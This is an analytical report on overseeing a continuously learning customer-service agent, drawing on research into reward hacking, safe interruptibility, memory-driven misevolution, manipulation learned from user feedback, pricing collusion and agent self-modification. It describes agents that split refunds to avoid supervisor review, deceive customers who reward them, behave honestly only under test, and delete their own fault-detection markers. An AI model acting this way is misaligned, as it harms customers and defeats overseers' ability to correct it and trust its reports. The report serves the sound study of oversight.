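An agent that updates every five hours does so 1,752 times a year. As an illustration, suppose that 1% of its updates are harmful and that the update gate catches 90% of those. About 17.5 harmful updates reach the gate each year and about 1.75 get past it. The probability that at least one gets past is:

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.10)¹⁷⁵² ≈ 0.83

If each of these cost $5,000 a day, the expected annual loss would be about $131,000 if correction took an average of 15 days, and about $9,000 if it took one day.

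The 83% figure assumes independence, meaning that each update has the same chance of being harmful and getting past the gate, whatever happened to the others. The average of 1.75 does not depend on this assumption. Suppose the gate reliably catches most kinds of harm but always misses one. In four years out of five the agent produces no updates of that kind, and in the fifth it produces eight or nine. The average is still about 1.75 a year, but the chance of any escape in a given year falls to 20%, and a year with escapes is much worse.

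Some clustering seems likely, because a learning process reinforces whatever raises its reward and will repeat a rewarded flaw that the gate cannot detect. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) cites an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated the filter on its actions. The gate may also fall behind as the agent improves. *Position: Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) points to evidence that fixed self-improvement loops become less effective as a model's ability to solve tasks outgrows its ability to check its own answers. A gate that uses the same model as its judge could have this weakness.

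The retailer could reduce the annual chance of an escape from 83% to 16% by adding a second gate that also catches 90% of harmful updates and whose misses are independent of the first gate's. To get down to 5% with a single gate, it would need one that catches about 99.7%. Keeping the original gate and updating once a week would also reduce the chance to about 5%, if a weekly update is no more likely to be harmful than a five-hourly one. That assumption is optimistic, because a week's learning makes a bigger change. Even so, a refund agent probably gains too little from learning every five hours to justify 34 times as many chances to go wrong.

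A stricter gate also rejects more good updates. If it wrongly rejects 5% of good updates, it stops about 87 of them a year, along with 16 harmful ones. About five in six rejections are then false alarms, and the studies of human reviewers show that frequent false alarms can make reviewers less attentive.

### When the rating stops tracking the aim

The calculations so far assume that someone can recognise a harmful update. Recognising one is harder when the firm judges updates by the same proxy that the agent is learning to increase.

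In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, argued that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law as "a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure." Settling a complaint properly tends to please the customer, so star ratings may have been a fair guide to service while nobody acted on them. Once an agent learns from the ratings, it can also raise them by giving undeserved refunds. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) mentions a program that learned to pause a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing.

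Goodhart's law also has a milder form that involves no trickery. Suppose an optimizer scores many candidate versions and selects the one with the highest rating. Each score combines real quality with error, such as an unusually cheerful group of customers, and the winner probably had some luck. If both parts follow bell curves, then on average:

real advantage = apparent advantage × V ÷ (V + E)

If error accounts for as much of the variance in the candidates' test scores as real differences in quality do, half of the winner's apparent advantage disappears in use. Testing more candidates tends to increase both the apparent advantage and the amount that disappears. A committee should therefore ask for the winner to be tested again on conversations that were not used to choose it.

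Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 paper on "multitask" incentives explains what happens to the work that nobody measures. In one version of their model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, and the employer can measure and pay for only the first. If effort on one task makes effort on the other more costly, a bonus for the first draws the worker away from the second. When the worker is indifferent to risk, the best bonus rate is:

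α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are how much a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively, is worth to the employer. C₁₂ is how strongly effort on one task raises the cost of extra effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it. If both tasks are worth 1 and C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂ is 0.5, the best bonus is 0.5. If the unmeasured task is worth 2 instead, the best bonus is zero and the employer should pay a flat wage. This depends on workers doing some of the unmeasured task without extra pay, as many teachers encourage curiosity even though tests don't measure it.

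An AI agent doesn't get tired, but its tasks still compete because one reply has to serve several aims. For example, asking a customer for a photograph of a broken kettle helps enforce the refund policy but irritates the customer. If the agent is judged only by the customer's rating, it has a reason to stop asking for photographs.

The comparison with wages is imperfect because halving the retailer's only reward would not make learning gentler. The behaviour that earned the most before would still earn the most. The retailer would have to add a competing term, such as a penalty for moving away from the fixed baseline, or limit the size of each update.

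Measuring more things, as a vendor would probably suggest and as Kore.ai claims to do with its seven scores, could still leave something important out. Strong incentives on what is measured draw effort away from what isn't, which could easily include fairness to customers who never leave ratings. Holmström and Milgrom also consider restricting what workers may do and giving hard-to-measure tasks to different people. The retailer could similarly let the agent learn how to talk to customers while a separate component, which never learns from ratings, decides how much to refund.

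### When the agent learns from being stopped

Human corrections create a further problem because each one changes the outcomes the agent learns from. Orseau and Armstrong illustrate this with a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, which is the more important job. It rains on half of the robot's trips outside, and a person has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Ignoring travel time, a trip outside then earns 0.5 on average, less than staying indoors. The robot therefore learns to avoid the job its owners most want done, although nobody meant the shutdowns to discourage trips outside.

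At the retailer, a supervisor confirms any refund above $200. To refund $300, the agent could open one request for the full amount or two for $150 each. The single request would please the customer more and earn a reward of 1 if approved, but the supervisor refuses half of such requests, and a refusal earns 0, so the average reward is 0.5. The two smaller requests together earn 0.6 and never reach the supervisor. An agent that learns from the rewards it actually receives will therefore learn to split its refunds. Its record will also show fewer refusals, which a committee might mistake for improvement.

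Whether an agent learns this way depends on how it calculates the value of a step. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard reinforcement-learning methods. Both maintain an estimate, Q, of the total future reward from taking a given action in a given situation. After each step they move the estimate towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q among the actions available next)

Sarsa: r + γ × (the Q of the action that comes next in practice)

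Here r is the immediate reward, and γ (gamma) is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When a supervisor overrides the agent, the supervisor chooses the next action. Sarsa includes that action in its estimate, so it gives a lower value to any step that tends to lead to an override. Q-learning uses the best action the agent could have taken, whether or not the supervisor allowed it. If γ is close to 1, a Sarsa agent values the single $300 request at about 0.5 and learns to split the refund, while a Q-learning agent values it at about 1 and keeps submitting it to the supervisor.

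Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, after repeated interruptions, it still learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property under certain conditions and that ordinary Sarsa does not. A small change fixes Sarsa by making its update use an action drawn from the agent's own policy (its rule for choosing actions) instead of the one the supervisor imposed. They extend the result to an idealised agent that no real computer could run, which answers the claim that a sufficiently capable agent must resist being switched off. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) studies several agents learning together and again finds Q-learning safely interruptible only if exploration, or how the agents try out their options, meets certain conditions.

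One of those conditions is that the agent must keep trying every action in every situation, which interruptions that always succeed could prevent. The proof therefore lets the agent ignore a shrinking share of stop commands. Under one schedule that meets the condition, the chance that a command works after t steps is 1 − 1/log t. If each conversation counts as a step, the agent would still ignore about one command in 13 after a month, which no retailer should accept. This requirement comes from a mathematical guarantee about the long run, and a stop button that always works may do little damage to learning in practice.

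Whether a learning method ignores interventions depends on the quantity it tries to optimise. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents small test environments for AI safety problems, gives a different explanation, based on whether a method learns about the policy it is following ("on-policy", like Sarsa) or can learn about a different one ("off-policy", like Q-learning). Langlois and Everitt show that this explanation is wrong, because their "virtual" Sarsa is on-policy but ignores interventions.

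Langlois and Everitt tested this in a simple environment where an agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one. Honest work earns 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns one more point in either. When the agent chooses the real task, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points. They trained each method 100 times, and all 100 runs of a given method reached the same result. They also ran two of the earlier test environments, in which an agent could disable its off switch or drink whisky that made its later actions erratic.

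| Method | Behaviour under the supervisor's simulation | Disables its off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Exploits the flaw openly, and the supervisor stops it | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | The same | No | Yes |
| Ordinary ("empirical") Sarsa | Chooses the simulated task, where nobody intervenes, and exploits the flaw there | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Behaves honestly in the simulation and exploits the flaw in reality | Yes | No |

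Evolution strategies try many variations of a policy and favour those that score best overall. They earned the most reward and produced the agent that would have passed a pre-release test. Langlois and Everitt suggest that the lower-scoring Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are arguably preferable, because their misbehaviour is obvious to the supervisor. The whisky results show that a method that ignores interference with its actions also ignores damage it does to itself.

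These environments were tiny and the retailer's agent is a language model, but the theory still gives some reason for concern. Developers commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods, which *AI Safety Gridworlds* lists among those that are not safely interruptible without modification. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether all methods that search directly for a good policy can easily be made safely interruptible. Software that tries many sets of instructions and keeps the highest-scoring one resembles evolution strategies more than Q-learning. If the scores include conversations that a supervisor overrode, the selection may favour instructions that lead the agent to avoid the supervisor.

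Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting interrupted histories like those conversations is likely to introduce its own bias. At the retailer, the only large refunds left in the records would be those the supervisor approved. Most of these probably received five stars, so large refunds would look better than they are.

The proof also assumes that the reward is already correct, which the retailer's is not. The agent should learn that a refused refund was wrong, but not that large requests attract supervisors. To separate the two, the retailer could have staff record why they refused a refund and use those reasons to correct the reward, while the committee watches for payments just below the $200 threshold. Orseau and Armstrong say that interruptions the agent can foresee may need a completely different solution, and the agent can easily foresee a committee review held every 30 days.

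### Setting the bounds in advance

One response is to exercise most of the control before the agent acts. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that reacting to an agent's behaviour cannot be enough, because intervening in each action destroys the autonomy that makes the agent useful, and reviewing overall patterns reveals some harms only after they have happened. The paper proposes that the person in charge write a "normative agenda" setting out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, what it should weigh when the rules don't cover a case, and the conditions for involving a human again. That person then inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda.

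One example is an AI secretary that declines meetings for the head of a research group. Each refusal is reasonable, but over a week most of them fall on students who need supervision. Approving refusals one by one would not have revealed this pattern. If there is a written commitment to students, an inspection can check whether the refusals, taken together, break it. The retailer's agenda might similarly include a commitment to treat persistent and easily discouraged customers alike, which no limit on individual refunds would ensure. Agreeing in advance on what triggers a stop also reduces delay, because nobody has to debate whether to stop while the money is going out. Legal schemes that permit a set range of changes rest on similar reasoning.

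A limit does not catch losses that stay below it. The earlier rule lets the average refund rise by 5% from $18.00. If every conversation is a complaint, the $5,000-a-day fault raises the average by $0.25, or 1.4%, which is too little to trigger the rule. A rise of the full 5% would lose the retailer $18,000 a day, or $540,000 between meetings. To keep losses to $30,000 a month, the committee would have to set the limit at five cents, but chance could move the daily average by about 13 cents. The rule would often trigger by chance unless the retailer averaged over a longer period or compared both versions on the same complaints.

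Baum and colleagues acknowledge that agendas and inspection records can create an illusion of control, and that supervising this way takes more time and attention than an unsupported person can give. They would postpone deploying a system that cannot meet their requirements. Their account covers a single human principal, and they say it would need further work to extend to an institution. An oversight committee is a harder case because its members may disagree about what the agenda means, and each may leave the inspection to the others.

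### Handing enforcement to software

If committees are too slow, a firm could let software enforce the limits and keep people out of the immediate response. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents can act at a speed and scale that make effective human oversight difficult, and that periodic reports may not show regulators what an agent is doing now. They favour continuing visibility into how agents behave, but do not propose automatic enforcement. The delay formula supports automatic enforcement. The $5,000-a-day fault costs about $3.50 a minute, so software that recognises it and stops the agent within a minute prevents almost all of the loss. The software can also check all 1,752 updates, including at night and on holidays, which no committee could do.

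The speed of automatic enforcement is only useful if the software recognises the fault. Somebody has to turn "unwarranted" into a rule, which becomes another proxy that the agent can learn to evade. A sensitive rule will also stop good service. Automatic enforcement therefore gives a lot of power to whoever sets the thresholds. If that is the team whose bonuses depend on the agent's sales, the retailer's software will quickly enforce the wrong limits.

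The case against committees is overwhelming if they must approve every update, but much weaker if they decide what the updates are for. A committee can decide at monthly meetings whether the retailer should accept lower ratings in return for refusing more doubtful claims, because that question does not change every five hours. This works provided that software enforces the decision and the members see cases in which the rule gave a bad result.

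### Keeping experiments away from customers

Liu and van der Schaar argue that agents should learn by trial and error only inside contained test environments until robust, continuous monitoring and intervention exist. They accept this limit even though they want agents to manage more of their own learning. In their view, human supervision has become a bottleneck, and learning procedures designed by people fail when tasks change.

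In a test environment, the agent can issue simulated refunds without costing anyone money or disclosing a real address. Engineers can discard a failed experiment completely, which they can't do with a conversation a customer remembers. The retailer can also let the agent try thousands of changes and release one a week, so 52 candidates a year go through the gate instead of 1,752.

Learning in a test environment leaves out customers' real reactions, which are the main reason for learning from outcomes at all. The agent could still learn from records of real conversations, but those show only what happened when an approved version behaved as usual. A test environment also offers little protection against an agent that behaves well only there, as the one trained with evolution strategies did.

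A limited trial on real customers reduces the daily cost of a fault, but not the total cost of detecting it. If the retailer sends 1% of conversations to a new version, the one-point fault costs $50 a day instead of $5,000. The trial produces only two extra refunds a day, though, so the excess would take about 112 days to reach three times the typical effect of chance. By then the fault would have cost about $5,600, roughly the same as finding it with equal confidence at full scale, which would take just over a day. The trial is more valuable against large faults, because they show up after a few conversations and the other 99% of customers never encounter them.

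## Experiments on how agents change as they learn

Several research groups have let agents learn in the laboratory, where they choose the reward and can test every version. Most used simulated customers or fixed sets of questions. The retailer can learn from their results which kinds of change can happen, and roughly how, but not how often its own agent would change in the same way.

Shao and colleagues ran the broadest set of tests, covering an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow. They use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that has harmful or unwanted results. In most of their tests, the agent was just getting better at its work, and nobody attacked it or fed it bad examples.

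### Practice that weakens refusals

Developers usually train language models to refuse dangerous requests. Shao and colleagues studied whether models still refuse them after further learning. They examined models that had used a method called Absolute Zero to train on programming problems the models wrote themselves. After this training, every model gave fewer safe answers to harmful requests. The researchers then repeated the training on two models and tested them every 10 steps for 200 steps. Safety declined gradually, so there was no single bad update to find and reverse.

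The self-written problems contained nothing harmful. The researchers also took the correct solutions from one model's practice and trained a fresh copy to imitate them. That copy gave safe answers to 52.25% of harmful requests, compared with 63.5% for the model that had learned by practising. Refusals seem fragile enough that harmless training can weaken them, although this comparison involved only one model. The practising model's score on a standard mathematics test rose from 54.0% to 72.6%, so a team that watched only that score would have seen only improvement.

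Extra training on 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe answers only partly repaired another model. Its share of safe answers rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below where it had started.

Memory produced a steeper fall in refusals, without any retraining. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba, worked on 50 real software problems for three rounds and condensed its experience into written strategies. The share of problems it solved rose from 46% to 60%. The researchers then gave it 160 requests for malicious software, such as viruses and ransomware. It refused 99.4% of them without the strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of requests that counted as successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the strategies, the remaining quarter ended in neither a refusal nor a successful attack.

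The agent with notes also received a longer prompt, which encouraged it to learn from earlier successes. The researchers did not test equally long notes on an unrelated subject, so the lessons, the length of the prompt or the encouragement could have caused the fall in refusals. The result is still relevant to the retailer, because a firm that installs a memory would usually add all three together. Adding a sentence that told the agent to treat its memories as reference only, and to decide for itself, raised refusals to 66.9%, which recovered only about a quarter of the lost refusals. The agent still solved 60% of its software problems, so the sentence did not make it worse at them.

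### One well-rated refund

Shao and colleagues also simulated a customer-service agent much like the retailer's. Qwen2.5-72B, an older language model, played both the customer and the agent for 100 conversations. A simulated evaluator rated each reply, and the agent stored the outcome in memory. Every 10 conversations, the researchers gave the agent 10 test queries.

The agent performed steadily until round 60, then suddenly did much worse. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. From then on it associated refunds with high ratings, and gradually came to prefer giving refunds whatever the customer had asked. The retailer's agent handles 100 conversations in about seven minutes.

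The number 60 is weak evidence because the researchers describe a single run. It is also unclear how the evaluator judged refunds, because its published instructions describe a sales test in which a simulated customer gives high marks only to a representative who lies about a drone. The run does show that one rewarded mistake can change an agent's behaviour, which is very different from the slow decline under self-training. A weekly review suited to slow decline could miss the whole episode.

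To compare more models, the researchers wrote 40 cases by hand, 10 each in sales, service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent six past interactions, three successful and three not, followed by a new query. The service prompt defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90 and listed how often each action had succeeded. In one case, the customer asked only about the exchange policy, and the agent issued a refund. In a medical case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a person who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. When asked about a gunshot wound, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 noted that its records favoured reassurance but told the patient to call an ambulance.

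The researchers report that leading models repeated what had worked before, against the interests of users or stakeholders, in more than 60% of cases on average. In the run that human judges also checked, OpenAI's GPT-5 failed 14 of the 40 cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 39. None of the seven models failed any case without the memories. The human judges and the language model that scored the answers disagreed on at most two cases for each model.

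Writing the memories by hand keeps the experiment controlled but also biases it, because three hand-picked successes favour refunds far more clearly than thousands of mixed records would. Still, companies do define success by satisfaction scores, and software that retrieves only the most relevant memories may give an agent a similarly one-sided selection. The cases are good evidence that memories can override a model's judgement, but a poor guide to how often ordinary business would produce such memories.

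In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues repeated the exercise with 40 cases and 11 newer models. The table gives the average share of unsafe answers in each field, calculated from the published results for each model. The first study's column uses the run that humans checked. "Warning" means an added prompt meant to limit the influence of the memories.

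| Field | First study, with memories | Follow-up, no memories | Follow-up, with memories | Follow-up, memories and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 80% | 48% | 81% | 54% |
| Service | 90% | 1% | 89% | 80% |
| Medicine | 71% | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Finance | 31% | 1% | 32% | 24% |

Service is the field closest to the retailer's, and it has the clearest result. Almost nine in ten answers were unsafe when the agent had memories, compared with almost none when it didn't. The sales result is less clear because about half the answers were unsafe even without memories. Shao and colleagues suggest that models resist bad lessons better when the stakes are obviously high, which fits the results for finance but not for medicine.

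Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a large exception to the averages. It gave no unsafe answers in any field, with or without memories, whereas OpenAI's GPT-5.2 went from 0% to 100% unsafe answers in service when it had memories. The choice of model can therefore matter more than the warning. In the first study, a similar warning had cut unsafe answers from 71.8% to 51.4% on average. In the follow-up, the warning cut GPT-5.2's unsafe answers in sales from 100% to 0% but made no difference in service. Two other models did worse in sales after the warning, though only by two cases out of ten.

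The two studies come from the same Shanghai laboratory and share several researchers, so the follow-up extends the original finding to newer models but does not independently confirm it.

### Tools, workflows and a change for the better

An agent can also harm a firm by reusing something that worked before. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent first writes a tool to unpack an archive and later receives an archive that may contain a file path crafted to reach protected system files. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool to remove names and telephone numbers from customer data and later used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postal codes, which could be used to identify the patients.

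Agents did worse when they built tools from borrowed code. The researchers hid malicious code in 371 copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn them into tools. The most cautious model refused only 7.28% of them, but it refused 69.0% when the prompt asked it to check for safety first. Liu and colleagues found a similar problem in newer models, which adopted between 82% and 95% of the malicious projects. Despite Claude's good record with memories, Claude Sonnet 4.5 adopted 86%. A reminder about safety cut its share to 3%, but Doubao, a model from ByteDance, still adopted 83% after the reminder.

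The workflow experiment used AFlow, which searches for better sequences of steps. After 20 rounds of search, the best workflow raised accuracy on programming exercises from 81.6% to 93.3%. The agent's refusal rate on requests for malicious software fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the rate of successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The new workflow produced three answers and then picked one. The picking step favoured complete answers, so it chose a program that really contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed a message. A committee could have approved a diagram of this workflow without noticing anything wrong. Adding an instruction to avoid unsafe answers at the picking step brought the refusal rate back up to only 13.1%.

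Learning does not always make an agent less safe. Liu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, an online forum for AI agents, and rewrite the file containing their core instructions. They then installed one agent's rewritten file in four models and showed each model 30 web pages with hidden malicious instructions. All four fell for fewer of them than before. The largest improvement was from 16 pages to 10, and two models improved by a single page. The researchers think the agents became more cautious because so many forum posts were about security.

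Agents that started with strict security instructions also rewrote them much less. However, the agents stored what they had learned in several places, including notes, log files and program code, and the researchers tested only the instruction file. To be complete, the retailer's update log would have to cover every place where the agent can store what it learns.

### Learning what customers reward

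The studies so far mostly measured harm that the training did not reward. A question more relevant to commercial agents is what happens when the reward is the customer's approval.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, a 2024 paper by Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues, describes early experiments in training language models on feedback from simulated users. The experiments covered several settings, including booking travel and offering emotional support. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users who rewarded it. For example, the booking agent learned to tell customers that a failed booking had succeeded.

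The researchers then made only 2% of the users susceptible. The models learned to recognise those users and treated the others normally. At the retailer, 2% would be 400 conversations a day. A reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user, and the average rating would look fine. Extra safety training and an automatic judge helped in some settings, but in others they led to subtler manipulation.

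The researchers simulated the users and built in the weakness, so the experiment could not show how many real customers would respond this way. Within months, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Liu and colleagues later trained models on answers preferred by biased simulated users and again found that honesty declined.

Memory can encourage the same sort of pretence. Shao and colleagues gave agents 30 tasks that needed tools the researchers had deliberately broken. One model invented a result in 63.3% of the tasks without memory and in 73.3% with a memory of earlier plans. The difference is only three tasks, though a second model showed the same increase.

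El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied sales directly. Their training had three steps:

1. A small language model reads a product description from Amazon and writes competing sales pitches. Its instructions are to encourage customers to buy "while staying true to the provided description".
2. Twenty simulated shoppers read two pitches, comment on them and choose one. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, plays all the shoppers, each with a different short biography.
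3. The model trains on the pitch that most shoppers chose. In a variant called text feedback, it also learns to predict the shoppers' comments.

The researchers used 1,024 electronic products for training and a different 1,024 for testing. They repeated the procedure for election speeches and social media posts. To measure deception, they had a larger model, GPT-4o, judge whether each sales pitch would probably count as unfair or deceptive under American consumer law. Its verdicts matched those of human readers on 18 of 20 pitches. In one example, the original model wrote about a case for a sports watch without mentioning the material. After training with text feedback, the model advertised "soft and flexible silicone", which the product description didn't mention.

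The best-known result is that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, even though the model had instructions to be truthful. The 6.3% means the trained model's pitch beat the original model's in about 56.3% of contests, where 50% would be a tie. The 14.0% is a relative increase, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, or from about 23 to 27 in every 1,024.

The 6.3% gain and the 14.0% rise in deception also come from different versions of the training. The method that gained 6.3% raised deception by 5.7%, while the text-feedback method raised it by 14.0% and gained 5.9%. There is also very little evidence for the headline deception figure, because GPT-4o checked the pitches three times and in two of those checks found exactly the same share of deceptive pitches before and after training.

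Other results in the same study are more convincing. When El and Zou described the shoppers by age, sex, education, income and place of residence, the text-feedback method raised the share of deceptive pitches from 2.44% to 3.58%. The share was higher in all three checks after training than in any of the three before it. At the retailer's volume, that rise would mean about 228 more deceptive conversations a day.

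A second model, Qwen3-8B, became more deceptive without selling noticeably more. Its share of deceptive pitches rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, while it won only 50.1% of contests against its earlier self. The retailer would have seen no change in sales to prompt a check on the agent's honesty.

Training a model to win approval can make it deceptive, but the result depends on the model, the task and the audience. On social media, training almost tripled the share of Qwen's posts that contained invented numbers, from 1.66% to 4.79%, while the other model's share fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. When the voters were the counterparts of the demographic shoppers, false figures in election speeches did not increase on average.

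Sales may have fewer safeguards than politics. When the researchers tried to train a model through OpenAI's service, the service rejected the election material but accepted the sales material.

### How far simulated customers support the claim

The published examples of the simulated shoppers' biographies describe Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the embittered actor from *Galaxy Quest*. One could reasonably doubt that an agent trained to please such shoppers had learned anything about real ones.

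El and Zou tested this by showing real people 49 pairs of product descriptions, one from the trained model and one from the original. The participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to its 55.9% among the simulated shoppers. El and Zou treated the 925 choices as independent, but only 38 people made them, each answering many questions, so the result is less certain than they calculated. Still, the trained model's advantage with simulated shoppers does seem to carry over to real people.

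The simulated customers judged persuasiveness without checking the descriptions or using the products, so they could not discover that a case was not silicone, return it and leave a one-star review. The test therefore does not show whether feedback from real customers would have taught the model to invent the claim about silicone. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may know more than simulated ones and may penalise invented claims.

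How much this matters depends on when the retailer measures the agent's reward. If the agent learns from sales or from ratings given at the end of a conversation, its customers know little more than the simulated shoppers did. If the retailer waits for returns and complaints, some of the agent's lies will start to lower its reward. The experiment would also resemble the market more closely if shoppers used AI assistants to buy things for them, because the agent would then be selling to language models in both.

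### Prices that rise without an agreement

Pricing experiments show that an agent can pursue profit successfully and still do something its firm would not want to defend. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello had competing sellers set prices by Q-learning, the trial-and-error method described earlier. Each program knew the recent prices and learned from its own profit. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could communicate only through their prices.

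The economists measured the outcome by placing the average profit between two reference points:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A value of 0 means the sellers compete fully, and 1 means they earn as much as a single monopolist. The programs typically reached between 0.7 and 0.9. When the economists forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then raised their prices back up over several rounds. The programs had in effect learned to punish undercutting, which is how human cartels discourage their members from lowering prices.

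Critics had two main doubts. First, learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds, and a program that changed its price every hour would need almost 23 years to complete even 200,000 rounds. Second, Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argued in 2023 that high prices in such experiments can come from programs that stop exploring too early, without any clever strategy. Customers would pay the same high prices in either case, but the remedy would differ.

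Experiments with language models have largely removed the doubt that pricing agents can quickly learn to charge more than the competitive price. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had GPT-4 set prices for competing sellers. They did not retrain the model, so any learning happened in the plans and observations that each agent wrote for itself and read before the next round. Prices rose above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds. Small changes in the wording of the instructions also affected prices, which were lower when the instructions reminded the agent that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales.

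These experiments used simplified markets with few sellers, and evidence from real markets needs to be considered separately. The retailer's agent does not currently set prices. If the firm later let it decide on discounts and learn from profit, the committee would have to look at competitors' prices as well as its own, because the agent's profit alone would not show whether it came from good service or reduced competition.

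### An agent that removed the evidence

Most of these agents exploited a reward that somebody else measured. An agent that can edit its own code may also be able to change how its reward is measured.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues presented in 2025, is a coding agent that proposes changes to its own program, tests the results and keeps promising versions as starting points for later ones. Its score on a test of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%. The agent sometimes claimed to have run a tool, such as a program's tests, when it had not, and in a smaller experiment the researchers used the Darwin Gödel Machine to correct this fault. Their software detected the false claims using special markers in the agent's records of tool use.

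One version received a perfect score because it had removed the code that recorded the markers, despite an instruction to leave the markers alone. The checking software could no longer find any false claims, although the fault remained. The researchers found out because they had kept every version and could read what had changed.

This is one case from one experiment, so it cannot show how often an agent would tamper with its records. It does show why the log, the reward calculation and the update gate should run on systems that the retailer's agent cannot edit, since an instruction not to touch them was not enough here.

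More testing would not have helped while the checker was wrong. Lo and Zhao (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, using a mathematical model in which an agent creates several variants of itself, scores them and learns from the best. Trying more variants brings the agent sooner to whatever behaviour the scoring favours, whether or not that is the intended behaviour. When it is the wrong behaviour, the agent's measured performance still improves throughout. Real outcomes can eventually correct the error in their model, but perhaps slowly. The retailer could score 500 candidate versions a week by star ratings without getting any closer to a fair refund policy.

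### What profit and satisfaction figures hide

None of these experiments followed a real company's accounts, so the table is a judgement about what the retailer would probably see in its monthly figures if its agent changed in the ways the researchers observed.

| Change in the agent | Satisfaction score | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Offers refunds that nobody requested | Rises | Falls, though a busy month can hide the loss |
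| Invents facts about products | Rises at first | Rises until returns and complaints arrive |
| Deceives the few customers who reward it | Hardly moves | Hardly moves |
| Becomes less likely to refuse harmful requests | Stays the same | Stays the same until something goes wrong |
| Reuses an unsafe tool | Stays the same, or rises because service is faster | The same |
| Learns to keep prices high | May fall | Rises |

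Looking at satisfaction and profit together would help with the refunds, because the two would move in opposite directions and somebody might ask why. It would not help with invented product facts in the first few weeks, when both figures could be rising. By the time returns pushed profit down, the agent would have gone through dozens of updates and trained on thousands of sales that it made by lying.

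It is even harder to notice when an agent stops refusing requests it should refuse. The coding agent solved more problems after it had become willing to write malicious software, and no customer would have complained. The retailer's agent might similarly become willing to give a caller someone else's address. If nobody asks for an address this month, the monthly figures won't show the change.

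## Tests that show whether an agent still serves its intended aims

Ordinary business figures don't show changes like these because they were not designed to measure the retailer's aims. A committee can do better by writing down, for each aim, what would count as failure, where the evidence would come from and how long it would take to arrive. It should choose the measures before seeing any results and keep at least one measure of each aim out of the reward signal, since the agent will learn to raise any number the signal includes.

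### Keeping customers

One of the retailer's strategic aims is to keep its customers. Checking whether customers are still buying after six months measures this much more closely than star ratings do, but takes far too long to guide an agent that updates every five hours. Star ratings arrive within minutes, so the retailer can use them for learning and use six-month retention to check the effects of that learning.

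In statistics, a surrogate is a quick measure that stands in for a slow outcome. A measure can correlate with the outcome without being a good surrogate. For example, customers who give five stars may stay longer because they already liked the shop, in which case using refunds to get more five-star ratings would not retain more customers.

The best evidence for surrogates comes from online platforms. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined 1,098 variants of Netflix's personalization algorithms in A/B tests, which divide users at random between versions and compare the results. Predictions from the first 14 days led to the same conclusion as the results measured after 63 days in about 95% of cases, though that figure is inflated because roughly 79% of the variants had no clear effect at 63 days. Of the variants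 that would have been launched based on these predictions, 79% turned out to be clear improvements and none proved clearly harmful. These launches would have included 65% of all the clear improvements.

Netflix predicted an outcome from early measurements of the same outcome, whereas star ratings and retention are different things. The retailer's closest equivalent would be whether a customer orders again within 14 days, but few people who buy a kettle need another that soon. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that 26 experts at a workshop agreed that early measurements work less well when purchases are infrequent.

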